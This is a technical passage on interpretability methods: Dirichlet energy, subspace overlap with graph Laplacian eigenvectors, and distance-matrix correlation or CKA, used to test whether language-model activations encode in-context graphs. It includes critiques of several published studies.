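$R$ and the standardised average can differ greatly. Suppose 100 dimensions carry a perfect grid and 90% of the variance, while the other 3,996 carry noise and the remaining 10%. Then $R$ is 0.9 × 0.586 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.85, close to the minimum. The standardised average is 3.14, almost exactly chance, because the noisy dimensions outnumber the others by 40 to 1. This probably explains the extra noise in Park and colleagues' standardised curves. Rotating the activation space also changes the standardised score, even though it leaves every distance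 between vectors the same.

After standardising, the energy of identical vectors is zero divided by zero, not infinite as Park and colleagues expect. Nearly identical vectors have a finite energy determined by their remaining differences. Standardising therefore stops a collapse from lowering the energy, but you can't detect the collapse from the energy.

### Chance and best values

The chance value of $R$ is its average when the 16 vectors are assigned to the nodes at random. Each edge then joins a random pair of vectors, whose squared distance averages $2S/(n-1)$. Multiplying by the number of edges, $|E|$, and dividing by $S$ gives an average $R$ of $2|E|/(n-1)$, which is 32/15 on the ring and 48/15 on the grid. This holds for vectors of any distribution or dimension. A label permutation test shows how much $R$ varies around this average from one random assignment to another.

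The best value is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which a two-dimensional layout reaches by using the two lowest eigenvectors. The table gives the best value and the chance value for each form. The standardised score in the table is divided by the number of nodes and the number of dimensions. For the degree-weighted form, the chance value on the grid is the average numerator divided by the average divisor.

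| Form of the score | Ring, chance | Ring, best | Grid, chance | Grid, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by total variance | 2.13 | 0.152 | 3.20 | 0.586 |
| Divided by all pairwise distances | 0.133 | 0.0095 | 0.200 | 0.037 |
| Degree-weighted | 1.07 | 0.076 | 1.07 | 0.218 |
| Standardised, per node and dimension | 2.13 | 0.152 | 3.20 | 0.586 |

On a ring, a value of 0.15 is therefore nearly perfect under the first row's form and worse than chance under the second's. To compare scores across forms and graphs, it helps to convert each one to (chance − score)/(chance − best), the fraction of the distance from chance to best. On the ring, this fraction is the same for the first three rows.

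The best value of $R$ doesn't guarantee a good drawing of the graph, because vectors that vary along only one dimension can reach it. If the node vectors vary only along the ring's cosine wave, the circle flattens into a line and its two sides coincide, but $R$ is still 0.152. On the grid, vectors that encode the column and ignore the row also reach the best value, 0.586, although they place the four words in each column at the same point.

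Conversely, a faithful arrangement can have a higher energy if it uses more dimensions. Ring vectors with equal variance on the one-cycle and two-cycle waves have an energy of 0.37, even though they keep all 16 nodes distinct and neighbours close.

### How energy changes with context

Park and colleagues plot the energy of Llama-3.1-8B's node vectors at several layers against context length, alongside the model's accuracy on graph tracing. On the grid, the ring and the hexagonal lattice, the energy falls as the context grows and reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to climb steeply. They report the same order of events for every graph in Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

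They conclude that the model learns the structure of the data before it can make valid predictions. They therefore propose that the model runs something like an internal energy minimisation, in which energy decays with context length. The results are consistent across five models and three graphs, so they are unlikely to be a coincidence. It is less clear how much of the fall in energy reflects graph structure.

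The main-text curves show raw energy, so shrinkage could account for part of the fall. For the other models, Park and colleagues plot an energy they call normalised, but they don't say what they divide by. Their main argument against a collapse is that the energy never reaches zero and the PCA plots show distinct points. On a connected graph, however, raw energy is at least the smallest non-zero eigenvalue times $S$, so an energy above zero shows only that the vectors aren't all identical. The variance could still have fallen a lot.

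The table implies that moving from a random arrangement to the best possible one at constant variance cuts the energy by 82% on the grid, from 3.2 to 0.586 per unit of variance, and by 83% on the 10-node ring. If raw energy starts near chance and falls by more than that, the vectors must have lost variance. A smaller fall could come from a better arrangement or from lost variance, and only $S$ can distinguish the two.

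Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the energy decays without vanishing. In their account, node vectors converge as the context grows and from layer to layer, which favours patterns that vary slowly over the graph. Variance moves from eigenvectors with high eigenvalues to those with low ones, lowering the eigenvalue average. The total energy falls towards a positive floor as long as the node vectors stay distinct.

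Lepori and colleagues' curves are less affected by shrinkage because they divide by all pairwise distances. In Gemma 3 12B, averaged over 50 assignments of words to a 5×5 grid, the normalised energy fell as the context grew, while the distance correlation rose. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the curves on the same grid were less orderly, though the distance correlation still rose. Together, the two sets of results make it likely that neighbours move closer relative to non-neighbours. They don't settle when this happens relative to changes in accuracy, because Lepori and colleagues didn't compare their energy curves with accuracy as Park and colleagues did.

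Total energy can be near chance even when the representations contain the prompt's graph, as the scrambled weekdays show. The energy of a set of vectors is the sum, over principal components, of the variance on each component times that component's normalised energy. Suppose the prompt's ring links each day to the day two later. The calendar circle fills the top two components, and it goes around twice for each trip around the prompt's ring. Its normalised energy on that ring is 2.45, slightly above the chance value of 2.33 for seven nodes. The prompt's own circle, in components three and four, could have a normalised energy as low as 0.75. The total would still stay near chance, because most of the variance lies on the calendar circle.

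Park and colleagues computed the energy separately for the top two components and for the next two, and found that the minimisation happens in components three and four. Anyone repeating this should divide each pair's energy by that pair's variance, because the energy also falls when the components simply shrink.

### Reading one published value

Kowalyshyn and colleagues test Llama-3.1-8B on walks over a 16-node ring and a 4×4 grid, including prompts that mix the two, using the residual stream after layer 26. They state that a lower degree-weighted energy means adjacent nodes are closer together. They report that the energy "shifts" from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens, and conclude that the internal geometry changes along with the model's behaviour. But the energy rose, so by their own criterion adjacent nodes moved slightly further apart.

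The numbers are most naturally read as describing a prompt with only ring walks. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report them in a sentence about the ring, which they describe as partial in the PCA plot at 200 tokens and clearly recoverable by 1,400. They turn to mixed prompts in the next paragraph, as a stronger test. However, the sentence with the numbers doesn't give the proportion of ring and grid walks in the prompt or the vocabulary the walks used.

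On the ring, the chance value is 1.07 and the best is 0.076. (The ± 0.076 in the reported score matches the best value by coincidence.) The short-context score is 28% of the way from chance to best, and the score at 1,400 tokens is 24% of the way. If the scores were for the grid instead, the fractions would be 34% and 28%. On either graph, neighbours are somewhat closer than chance, and they don't get closer with more context. In terms of the walk, the correlation between the node vectors of consecutive words falls from about 0.22 to 0.17.

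The rise of 0.043 is smaller than the reported uncertainty, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues don't say whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error, or how many walks it covers. They give no uncertainty for the short-context value. The safest conclusion is that the energy didn't measurably change, which is still a problem for the claim that geometry and behaviour change together. In the ICLR Blogposts reproduction, the model was already accurate on the grid well before 1,400 tokens, so one would expect the reorganisation to be well under way by then.

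The starting score, measured on a short context, is also oddly low. It is already well below the value of about 1.07 expected for unrelated words in random positions before the context has any effect. The model could have started copying information from the previous word into each vector within the first few tokens, which would bring neighbours closer. The short context may also be missing some words. A random walk on a 16-node ring takes 120 steps on average to visit every node, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues compute the score from the words present in a trailing window, whose length they don't give. If some words were absent, the first score describes a smaller graph with different chance and best values.

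These scores are consistent with their PCA plots. Suppose a share $p$ of the variance lies on the ring's two lowest eigenvectors, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 13, whose average degree-weighted eigenvalue is 1.22. A score of 0.828 then corresponds to $p = 0.34$, and 0.785 to $p = 0.38$. If the variance were spread evenly over all 15 eigenvectors, those two would have 13%. A third of the variance on the two lowest eigenvectors, with about 5% on each of the others, is easily enough for PCA to show a clear ring. The remaining two thirds keep the energy high, but a plot of the top two components leaves them out.

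## Measuring overlap with the low eigenvectors

Subspace overlap quantifies the resemblance visible in a PCA plot by comparing the leading principal components with the graph's low eigenvectors. Like the plot, it can look good even when most of the variance lies outside those components. It has to compare the subspaces as a whole, because two sets of vectors can span the same subspace without matching one by one.

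### Computing the overlap

The overlap uses each principal component's scores, the 16 numbers that give the nodes' positions along that component. The scores for the first $k$ components of the centred node vectors, with each component's scores scaled to length 1, form the columns of a 16×$k$ matrix $P$. Eigenvectors 2 to $k+1$ of the Laplacian form the columns of a second matrix, $U$, leaving out the constant first eigenvector.

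The $k \times k$ matrix $C = P^\top U$ then holds the cosine between every component and every eigenvector. The principal angles between the two subspaces are the arccosines of the singular values $\sigma_i$ of this matrix, a definition set out by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors at right angles to that first pair, and so on. Subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine of these angles:

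$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2.$$

Because of the second equality, we can square every entry of $C$, add the squares and divide by $k$ instead of computing the angles.

If the components are unrelated to a 16-node graph, each has on average 1/15 of its squared length along each of the 15 non-constant eigenvectors. The chance level of the overlap is therefore $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.13 for $k = 2$. For two random planes the standard deviation is 0.08, so an overlap of 0.25 is unremarkable. The chance level rises with $k$ and reaches 1 at $k = 15$, when both subspaces are the whole 15-dimensional space.

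Some ways of choosing $k$ are unsuitable because they make the chance level too high. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same overlap to compare a model's hidden states at different layers, taking enough dimensions at each layer to explain 95% of the variance. With 16 node vectors, that rule could easily require 14 dimensions, which would raise the chance level to 0.93.

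Choosing the components after looking at them also raises the chance level. For walks on a 3×3 grid of words, *Priors in Time* (2025) describes checking whether components one and two or components two and three best reflected the graph, and plotting the better pair. With nine nodes, the chance overlap is 0.25 for a fixed pair and about 0.3 for the better of these two pairs. Researchers want this choice because the graph's structure may not lie in the top two components. For example, Park and colleagues' ring in Llama-3.2-1B appeared in components two and three, so the top two would score at most about 0.5 on it.

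A fairer way to allow the same freedom is to measure how much of the plane spanned by eigenvectors 2 and 3 lies within the top $j$ components, for $j = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. A perfect ring in components 2 and 3 would score 0, 0.5 and 1 at $j = 1, 2, 3$. With 16 nodes, the chance levels are 0.07, 0.13 and 0.2.

### When eigenvalues coincide

In both running examples, eigenvectors 2 and 3 have the same eigenvalue. Any rotation of the pair within their plane gives two equally valid eigenvectors, so the vector that the software returns as eigenvector 2 is arbitrary. Comparing the first component with eigenvector 2 and the second with eigenvector 3, instead of using the matrix, therefore fails on both graphs.

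On the ring, rotating the pair amounts to choosing where the wave starts. Suppose the software returns a cosine wave that peaks at node 1 and a sine wave that peaks at node 5, while the network's first component peaks at node 3 and its second at node 7. Both pairs draw the same circle. Two nodes on a 16-node ring are 45° apart, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \\ -0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

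The four squared entries sum to 2, so the overlap is exactly 1, even though each matched cosine is only 0.71. A 90° rotation would reduce both matched cosines to 0 and leave the overlap at 1. On the grid, a 45° rotation means the network's components run along the diagonals while the eigenvectors run along the rows and columns.

Repeated eigenvalues are common in the graphs researchers often test. *Eigenvectors of graph Laplacians* (2023) derives that on a ring with an even number of nodes, every eigenvalue occurs twice except the smallest, 0, and the largest, 4. More generally, repeats occur in every graph with more than two nodes where all nodes occupy equivalent positions. *Minimal Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Abelian Groups* (2026) makes this point with a graph of six nodes in two groups of three, where every node is linked to all three nodes in the other group. The eigenvalue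 3 occurs four times, so no plane is uniquely the lowest. The only sensible choice is $k = 4$, but its chance level is 0.8 because there are only five non-constant dimensions, so overlap is almost uninformative for this graph.

The ambiguity affects real calculations. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) reports that the default routines in two standard Python libraries, NumPy and SciPy, tend to return eigenvectors of the same matrix with different signs or a different basis. Two researchers could therefore get different cosines from identical activations. Taking absolute values of the cosines removes the effect of the signs, but not the effect of a different basis.

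The same caution applies to any measure that pairs eigenvectors by rank. Sarkar (2026), in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, built nearest-neighbour graphs from an image model's and a text model's vectors for 1,000 captioned images, then fitted a 50×50 matrix that converts one graph's low eigenvectors into the other's. The two graphs had very similar eigenvalues, but on average less than 5% of each row's squared weight fell on the diagonal, which pairs eigenvectors of equal rank. A low diagonal alone could mean that the two models share a subspace and differ by a rotation. Sarkar also measured how far the matrix was from a rotation and found an error of 70, where a pure rotation would give 0, so a rotation doesn't explain the low diagonal here. The result also shows that similar eigenvalues don't imply similar eigenvectors.

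### The published cosines

Park and colleagues report matched cosines for three graphs. Each pair of cosines gives a lower bound on the overlap, because the unreported off-diagonal entries can only add to the sum of squares. The chance levels below assume the graph sizes they used elsewhere.

| Graph | Component 1 with eigenvector 2 | Component 2 with eigenvector 3 | Lowest possible overlap | Chance overlap |
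|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (16 nodes) | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Ring (10 nodes) | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Hexagonal lattice (30 nodes) | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The grid and ring results are strong because the top two components span nearly the same plane as the low eigenvectors, whatever the missing entries are. The cosines between matched vectors are surprisingly high. If both bases were arbitrary, both cosines would be at least 0.95 only a fifth of the time, and at least 0.93 about a quarter of the time, even if the planes were identical. Park and colleagues may have rotated one basis to fit the other, which would be legitimate, but they don't mention it.

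The hexagonal lattice is harder to interpret. Its two cosines are both about 0.75, as a rotation of 41° or 42° would produce in a perfectly matched plane. Their near equality is some evidence of such a rotation, but a poorly matched plane could also produce these values. The overlap could be anywhere between 0.56 and almost 1, and the other two entries of the matrix are needed to determine it. Even 0.56 would be far above chance.

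The ring's cosines come from layer 10, "in which the ring is observed", while the grid's and the hexagonal lattice's come from the last layer. Searching a few dozen layers can't have created the match, because two random planes among 10 nodes overlap by as much as 0.88 less than once in a million tries. But the score describes a layer chosen because the ring was visible there, and it doesn't show how well the ring matches in the last layer.

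### Why minimum energy gives the low eigenvectors

Park and colleagues include these cosines as a check on their theorem that minimum-energy node vectors, given a minimum spread, have the low eigenvectors as their principal components. The minimum spread is a set of lower bounds on the singular values of the matrix $X$ of node vectors, $\sigma_k(X) \geq \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_1 > \epsilon_2 > \dots > \epsilon_s > 0$. The $k$-th singular value measures how far the node vectors spread, before centring, along their $k$-th principal direction. By the theorem, the first $s$ principal components are the second through $(s+1)$-th eigenvectors, in order.

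The proof first splits $X$ into its singular directions. If $u_k$ is the list of node scores for direction $k$, scaled to length 1, the energy is

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top L X) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, u_k^\top L u_k.$$

Every term is at least zero, so making a singular value larger than necessary can't reduce the sum. Each singular value therefore equals its lower bound, or zero if it has none.

What remains is to choose the patterns $u_k$, which must be at right angles to each other. The sum can be rewritten as

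$$\sum_{k=1}^{s} (\epsilon_k^2 - \epsilon_{k+1}^2) \sum_{j \le k} u_j^\top L u_j, \qquad \epsilon_{s+1} = 0.$$

Because the floors decrease, every bracket is positive. Ky Fan proved in 1949 that the inner sum is smallest when $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are the first $k$ eigenvectors. The same choice minimises every inner sum at once, so it minimises the total, and the largest spread goes to the slowest pattern. For example, suppose spreads of 2 and 1 are assigned to the eigenvalues 0.586 and 2 on the four-node path. If the larger spread goes to the slower pattern, the total is 4 × 0.586 + 1 × 2 = 4.3. With the opposite assignment, it is 8.6.

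The constant pattern is the slowest and has zero Dirichlet energy, so it fills the first floor. PCA's centring then removes it, and the remaining eigenvectors become the principal components. So $s$ floors give $s-1$ components, not the $s$ stated in the theorem, and a two-dimensional layout needs three floors.

When two eigenvalues are equal, the theorem determines the plane spanned by their eigenvectors but not the rotation within it. For the ring and the grid, it therefore predicts an overlap of 1 but not the values of the matched cosines that Park and colleagues used to test it.

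The theorem's result depends on the floors on the singular values. Without them, the minimum energy is zero and all the node vectors coincide. With a floor on only the first two singular values, the centred vectors lie on a line. So the theorem assumes that something keeps the vectors spread out in at least two directions after centring, but doesn't explain what. It also assumes that a large spread can go with any pattern across the nodes. In a language model, ordinary word meanings can tie a large spread to one particular pattern. With the scrambled weekdays, for example, a minimiser free to choose the pattern would have put the prompt's ring in the top two components, but the calendar circle occupied them.

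### Disconnected graphs

The theorem also applies to a graph in several pieces, but the result is less useful because the first principal components are zero-energy patterns that only identify the pieces. Suppose we cut the 4×4 grid down the middle into two 2×4 halves. The first principal component of the minimising vectors only separates the left half from the right. The second is some mixture of the slowest patterns within the two halves. These patterns change from row to row but not within a row, so the two nodes in each row of a half land on the same point.

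Park and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the graph appears in the activations fairly suddenly. Until the prompt has shown enough edges to join most nodes into one piece, the low-energy patterns show little except which piece each node belongs to. They compare this with percolation, where adding random links between nodes abruptly produces one large connected cluster, but call the analogy loose because their graphs are small.

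The argument suits the ring better than the grid. The ring's pairs are drawn at random, so the edges seen so far can form separate pieces, and connecting all 10 nodes takes about 19 pairs on average. The grid's edges come from a single walk, so the words that have appeared are always connected, even early in the prompt when some words are still missing.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

Repeated eigenvalues also restrict $k$, because a cut between two equal eigenvalues makes the target subspace arbitrary. On the 16-node ring, every non-zero eigenvalue except the largest comes in a pair, so $k$ should be even. Even if the vectors match the one-cycle and two-cycle waves perfectly, the overlap at $k = 3$ could be anything from 0.67 to 1, depending on which two-cycle wave the software lists first. The grid's non-zero eigenvalues begin 0.586 (twice), 1.172, 2 (twice), 2.586 (twice), so 2,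 3, 5 and 7 are safe choices for $k$ and 4 is not.

Eigenvalues that are close but unequal cause a milder version of the problem, because a small change in the matrix can then rotate its eigenvectors a long way. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits this rotation. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) informally explains the theorem as a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the gap between eigenvalues and the noise is the size of the change.

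The version that Yu and colleagues prove is convenient here. Take the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of one symmetric matrix, and the corresponding $k$ of a second matrix that differs from it by $E$. Let $\|E\|$ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of $E$, and let the gap be the difference between the first matrix's $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th eigenvalues. Their bound on the principal angles, restated in terms of overlap, is

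$$\text{overlap} \geq 1 - 4\left(\frac{\|E\|}{\text{gap}}\right)^2.$$

If the difference is a tenth of the gap, the two subspaces overlap by at least 0.96. The guarantee vanishes at half the gap, and Yu and colleagues construct two matrices that differ by barely more than that and whose leading subspaces are orthogonal. They also show that when the bound is small, some rotation brings the two sets of eigenvectors close together, but individual eigenvectors may not match without it.

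In graph tests, sampling noise affects the 16×16 table of inner products between centred node vectors. The table's eigenvectors give the nodes' scores on each principal component, and its eigenvalues are the components' variances. Suppose the second component has 20% of the variance and the third has 15%. If averaging over too few occurrences changes the table by 1% of the total variance, the measured plane of the first two components overlaps the true one by at least 0.84. If the change is 2.5%, the overlap has no guaranteed minimum, and a low overlap with the graph could mean that noise has mixed components two and three.

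If the test uses a block of eigenvectors from the middle of the list, such as only the ring's two-cycle waves, the eigenvalue gaps on both sides of the block matter. Either way, $k$ should come from the graph's eigenvalues before anyone looks at the activations. The gaps between the components' variances then show how much to trust the result.

### Which matrix supplies the eigenvectors

Yang and colleagues argue that the model effectively works with a reweighted grid, in which each edge's weight is proportional to the product of its two nodes' visit rates. They propose replacing the Laplacian's eigenvectors with those of a normalised matrix built from these weights. In a plot, the new eigenvectors reproduce the bulge in the middle of the grid better than the originals.

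The two targets are hard to tell apart by overlap. On the 4×4 grid, the plane that Yang and colleagues plot overlaps the Laplacian's low plane by 0.93. Their convergence theorem applies to the node vectors after each is multiplied by the square root of its weighted degree. Undoing that multiplication gives the pattern for the node vectors themselves, which raises the overlap to 0.999 and nearly removes the bulge. Park and colleagues' lower limit of 0.91 on the grid is compatible with any of these targets, so the ordinary Laplacian is a reasonable default.

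### How much variance the overlap leaves out

Overlap weights the top $k$ components equally, regardless of how much variance they explain. Suppose the ring's two lowest waves each hold 10% of the variance, and the other 80% is spread evenly over 13 patterns at about 6% each. The top two components are exactly the low eigenvectors, so the overlap is 1, even though 80% of the variance lies outside them.

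The share of variance on each eigenvector, the $p_k$ of the normalised energy, fills this gap. Summed over the low eigenvectors, the shares give the low plane's portion of the total variance, which is 0.2 in this example against a chance level of 2/15, or 0.13. To see how this relates to overlap, let $v_j$ be the fraction of variance on component $j$ and $P_j$ its score list. For the plane spanned by eigenvectors 2 and 3,

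$$p_2 + p_3 = \sum_j v_j \, \|U^\top P_j\|^2.$$

Overlap adds up the same squared lengths, but gives the top $k$ components equal weight and all the others none.

This difference also makes overlap sensitive to small changes in variance. Suppose the ring's cosine wave has 60% of the variance, an unrelated pattern has 15% and the sine wave has 14%. The top two components are the cosine wave and the unrelated pattern, so the overlap is 0.5. If two percentage points of variance moved from the unrelated pattern to the sine wave, the overlap would jump to 1, while the low plane's share would only rise from 74% to 76%. The shares involve no cut-off between components, and they don't depend on how the software rotates a pair as long as we add the pair's shares together.

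Trained networks may usually have high overlap with a modest share. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) covers networks that learn a graph in their weights during training. In its plots, the vectors from Node2Vec, a simple method that learns one vector per node, closely match the low eigenvectors. The geometry in Transformers is similar but much less tidy. The paper conjectures that Transformers have the same preference for low eigenvectors, diluted by a tendency to store each edge as a separate association. This dilution could lower the shares and leave the overlap high, so reporting both would help test the conjecture.

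A prompt that mixes two graphs needs the same pair of measurements. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used the same 16 words for a ring and a grid in one set of mixed prompts, and concluded from PCA that the model encodes the two graphs in orthogonal subspaces. Principal components are orthogonal by construction, so their orthogonality isn't evidence for this. The claim depends on whether one set of components matches the ring and another matches the grid. The planes of the two graphs' low eigenvectors overlap by 0.13 on average when the words are arranged at random. Kowalyshyn and colleagues name measuring subspace angles to the Laplacian's eigenvectors as an immediate next step.

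### Shares across layers

Yang and colleagues directly measured something close to the shares. They reproduced the graph-tracing experiment in Llama-3.1-8B, rescaled the matrix of word vectors at every layer to the same total squared length, and split the energy into contributions from each eigenvector of their reweighted matrix. The total energy fell from layer to layer, while the contributions from the first two eigenvectors they plot rose.

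After the rescaling, an eigenvector's energy is its eigenvalue times the share of the representations' squared length that lies along it. The eigenvalue is the same at every layer, so the energy rises only if the share rises. If the two lowest eigenvectors gain energy while the total falls, eigenvectors with higher eigenvalues must lose more energy than those two gain. This combination is better evidence of reorganisation than a fall in raw energy.

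Yang and colleagues don't say that they subtracted the mean before rescaling. If they didn't, a change in the component that all words share would raise or lower all the curves by the same factor, so it can't explain why the low curves rise while the total falls.

The measurement supports their view that depth favours slow patterns, but they plot only five eigenvectors, so the curves don't show which faster patterns lose variance. They also compare layers, not context lengths. Computing the variance shares at each context length would show whether the slow patterns gain variance while the Dirichlet energy that Park and colleagues measured falls.

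## Comparing distances in the activations with distances in the graph

Distance-matrix correlation uses every pair of concepts, whereas Dirichlet energy measures only the distances between neighbours and subspace overlap uses only a few leading components. For 16 words, the researcher correlates the 120 pairwise distances between node vectors with the 120 distances between the same pairs of nodes on the graph.

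### Representational similarity analysis

The method comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because it is hard to define which unit in a computational model corresponds to which small volume of brain tissue recorded by a scanner. They instead computed, for each system, a table of how different its responses are to every pair of stimuli. These tables have the same rows and columns, so they can be compared directly. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early use of the method on the inferior temporal cortex of humans and monkeys as they looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. The human data came from fMRI and the monkey data from recordings of single neurons.

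One of the two tables can come from a graph. *The Neural Representational Space of Social Memory* describes an fMRI experiment that built such a table from social networks of faces. No path joins people in separate networks, so they have no hop count (the number of edges on the shortest path), and the experimenters had to choose a value for those pairs. In the comparison that covered all 12 faces, they coded connected faces as the least dissimilar, unconnected faces in the same network as more dissimilar, and faces in different networks as the most dissimilar.

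With 16 node vectors in 4,096 dimensions, some linear map from the activations will almost always fit any layout exactly, including the layout of a wrong graph. A good linear fit to the grid's coordinates is therefore little evidence that the activations are shaped like the grid. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves a general version of this. When there are at least as many dimensions as examples, any score that invertible linear transformations leave unchanged gives the same value for all full-rank representations. Distances don't have this problem, because stretching the space changes them.

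The correlation is also easier to compare with chance than the energy is. If we assign the node vectors to the nodes at random, the correlation averages exactly 0 on any graph, while the average energy depends on the number of edges.

### What a perfect ring and a perfect grid score

When the 16-node ring is laid out on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two nodes $h$ hops apart is $2\sin(\pi h/16)$. This is 0.39 at one hop, 1.41 at four and 2 at eight. The distance always rises with the hop count, but by less each time, and the eighth hop adds only 0.04. So even for a perfect circle, the Pearson correlation between straight-line distance and hop count, which measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, is 0.975. Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, is exactly 1.

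Straight-line distances in a perfect, evenly spaced 4×4 grid have a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with hop count and a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlations are below 1 because straight-line distance is shorter than hop count when two words differ in both row and column. Two words in the same row and three columns apart are 3 hops and 3 units apart. Two words separated by two rows and two columns are farther apart in hops (4) but closer in straight-line distance (2.83 units).

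Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because researchers can rarely justify assuming a linear relationship. For targets with many ties, such as hop counts, they recommend Kendall's tau-a. This is the share of pairs of distances that are in the same order in both tables, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Ties count toward neither share, so they lower the maximum below 1. On the ring, 868 of the 7,140 pairs of distances are tied, and the maximum is 0.88.

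This penalty is worth accepting because other coefficients can favour a crude target with many ties over a true one that makes finer predictions. This matters when comparing hop count with a smoother distance on the same graph. Tau-a is slow to compute, and Schütt and colleagues later proposed rho-a, a variant of Spearman's coefficient, for the same purpose.

### Choosing the target distance

Hop count is the most common target, but there are at least three others, and each favours a different arrangement.

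**Spectral layout distance** is the straight-line distance between two nodes in the drawing made from eigenvectors 2 and 3. Activations that reproduce the drawing get a perfect score, so this measure is similar to subspace overlap. However, the drawing can put nodes in the wrong order of distance. The spectral layout of a 16-word line is a horseshoe, in which word 1 is 2.16 units from word 8 but only 1.99 from word 16, at the other end of the line.

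**Resistance distance** treats each edge as a one-ohm resistor and measures the electrical resistance between two nodes. It uses all the eigenvectors, each weighted by its inverse eigenvalue:

$$r_{ij} = \sum_{k \geq 2} \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,\big(u_k(i) - u_k(j)\big)^2.$$

Extra routes between two nodes lower the resistance between them. On the 4×4 grid, the resistance is 0.70 between a corner and its neighbour, which are one hop apart, and 0.71 between two inner nodes diagonal to each other, which are two hops apart. The resistance between opposite corners is 1.86. On a line, there is only one route between any two nodes, so resistance equals hop count.

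**Diffusion distance** imagines placing a unit of heat on one node and letting it spread along the edges for a time $t$. Two nodes are close if heat from each ends up in nearly the same places. The formula is

$$d_t(i,j)^2 = \sum_{k \geq 2} e^{-2\lambda_k t}\,\big(u_k(i) - u_k(j)\big)^2.$$

Sarkar uses the same kind of exponential weights to describe each point in a nearest-neighbour graph at several scales. At $t = 0$ all pairs are equally far apart. As $t$ grows, the weight shifts to the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. On the ring and the square grid these are eigenvectors 2 and 3, so the distances approach those of the spectral layout, up to scale. On a 16-word line, eigenvectors 2 and 3 have different eigenvalues (0.038 and 0.152), so the distances eventually depend on eigenvector 2 alone.

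The table shows each distance on the 16-node ring as a fraction of its largest value.

| Target | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 6 hops | 8 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop count | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Spectral layout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Resistance | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Diffusion, $t = 1$ | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |

On a ring, all four put the pairs in the same order, so a Pearson correlation can distinguish between them but a rank correlation can't. With hop count as the target, the score depends on getting distances to the far side of the ring right, while diffusion distance at $t = 1$ barely separates nodes four hops apart from nodes eight hops apart. Hop count is the easiest target to explain and requires no extra parameter, but it is not the distance that a low-energy arrangement produces. A researcher who expects the spectral layout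 should use it as the target and report that choice, which can change the score by more than 0.1. For example, the horseshoe scores 1 against its own layout and 0.84 against hop count.

### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers more often compare representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from the 16×16 table of inner products between centred node vectors rather than from distances. CKA multiplies two such tables entry by entry, sums the products, and divides the sum by the Frobenius norm of each table. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that the result equals the cosine similarity between the two tables of squared distances, once both are centred so that their rows and columns sum to zero.

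Resistance distance fits this equivalence exactly, because it is the squared distance between nodes when eigenvector $k$ is scaled by $1/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite CKA as an overlap between eigenvectors weighted by the variance that each explains. Applied to a graph, their formula becomes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}},$$

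where $p_k$ is the share of variance on eigenvector $k$, $v_j$ is the fraction of variance on principal component $j$, and $w_k$ is the graph's weight for eigenvector $k$. With resistance as the target, $w_k = 1/\lambda_k$. Normalised energy multiplies the same shares by $\lambda_k$, so it penalises variance on fast patterns where CKA rewards variance on slow ones.

With so few nodes, CKA can be well above zero even when the activations don't match the graph. On the 16-node ring with resistance as the target, a perfect circle scores 0.96, and the same circle with its labels shuffled averages 0.21. Sixteen equally spaced vectors, which have no ring structure, score 0.56. Williams notes that the problem is worse without centring, since three points in a plane can't score below a third. Distance-matrix correlation avoids the problem by using only the 120 distinct pairs and subtracting their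 mean.

*RL's Razor* (2025) also defines a local version of CKA, which keeps only the pairs that are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both representations. This is a drawback for a graph test, because if two words joined by an edge are far apart in the activations, the pair is left out and doesn't lower the score.

### Energy as a comparison with the adjacency matrix

Pairwise-normalised energy, the version that Lepori and colleagues use, is closely related to a distance-matrix correlation. Suppose the target is the adjacency matrix, which is 1 for neighbours and 0 for everyone else. Let $q$ be the fraction of pairs that are edges, and let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the squared distances between node vectors. The Pearson correlation between the adjacency entries and the squared distances is then

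$$\text{corr} = \frac{R_{\text{pair}} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} \cdot \frac{m}{s}.$$

The sign of the correlation shows whether neighbours are closer together than average. For a perfect circle, the correlation is −0.57 rather than −1, because the adjacency matrix doesn't distinguish nodes two hops apart from nodes eight hops apart.

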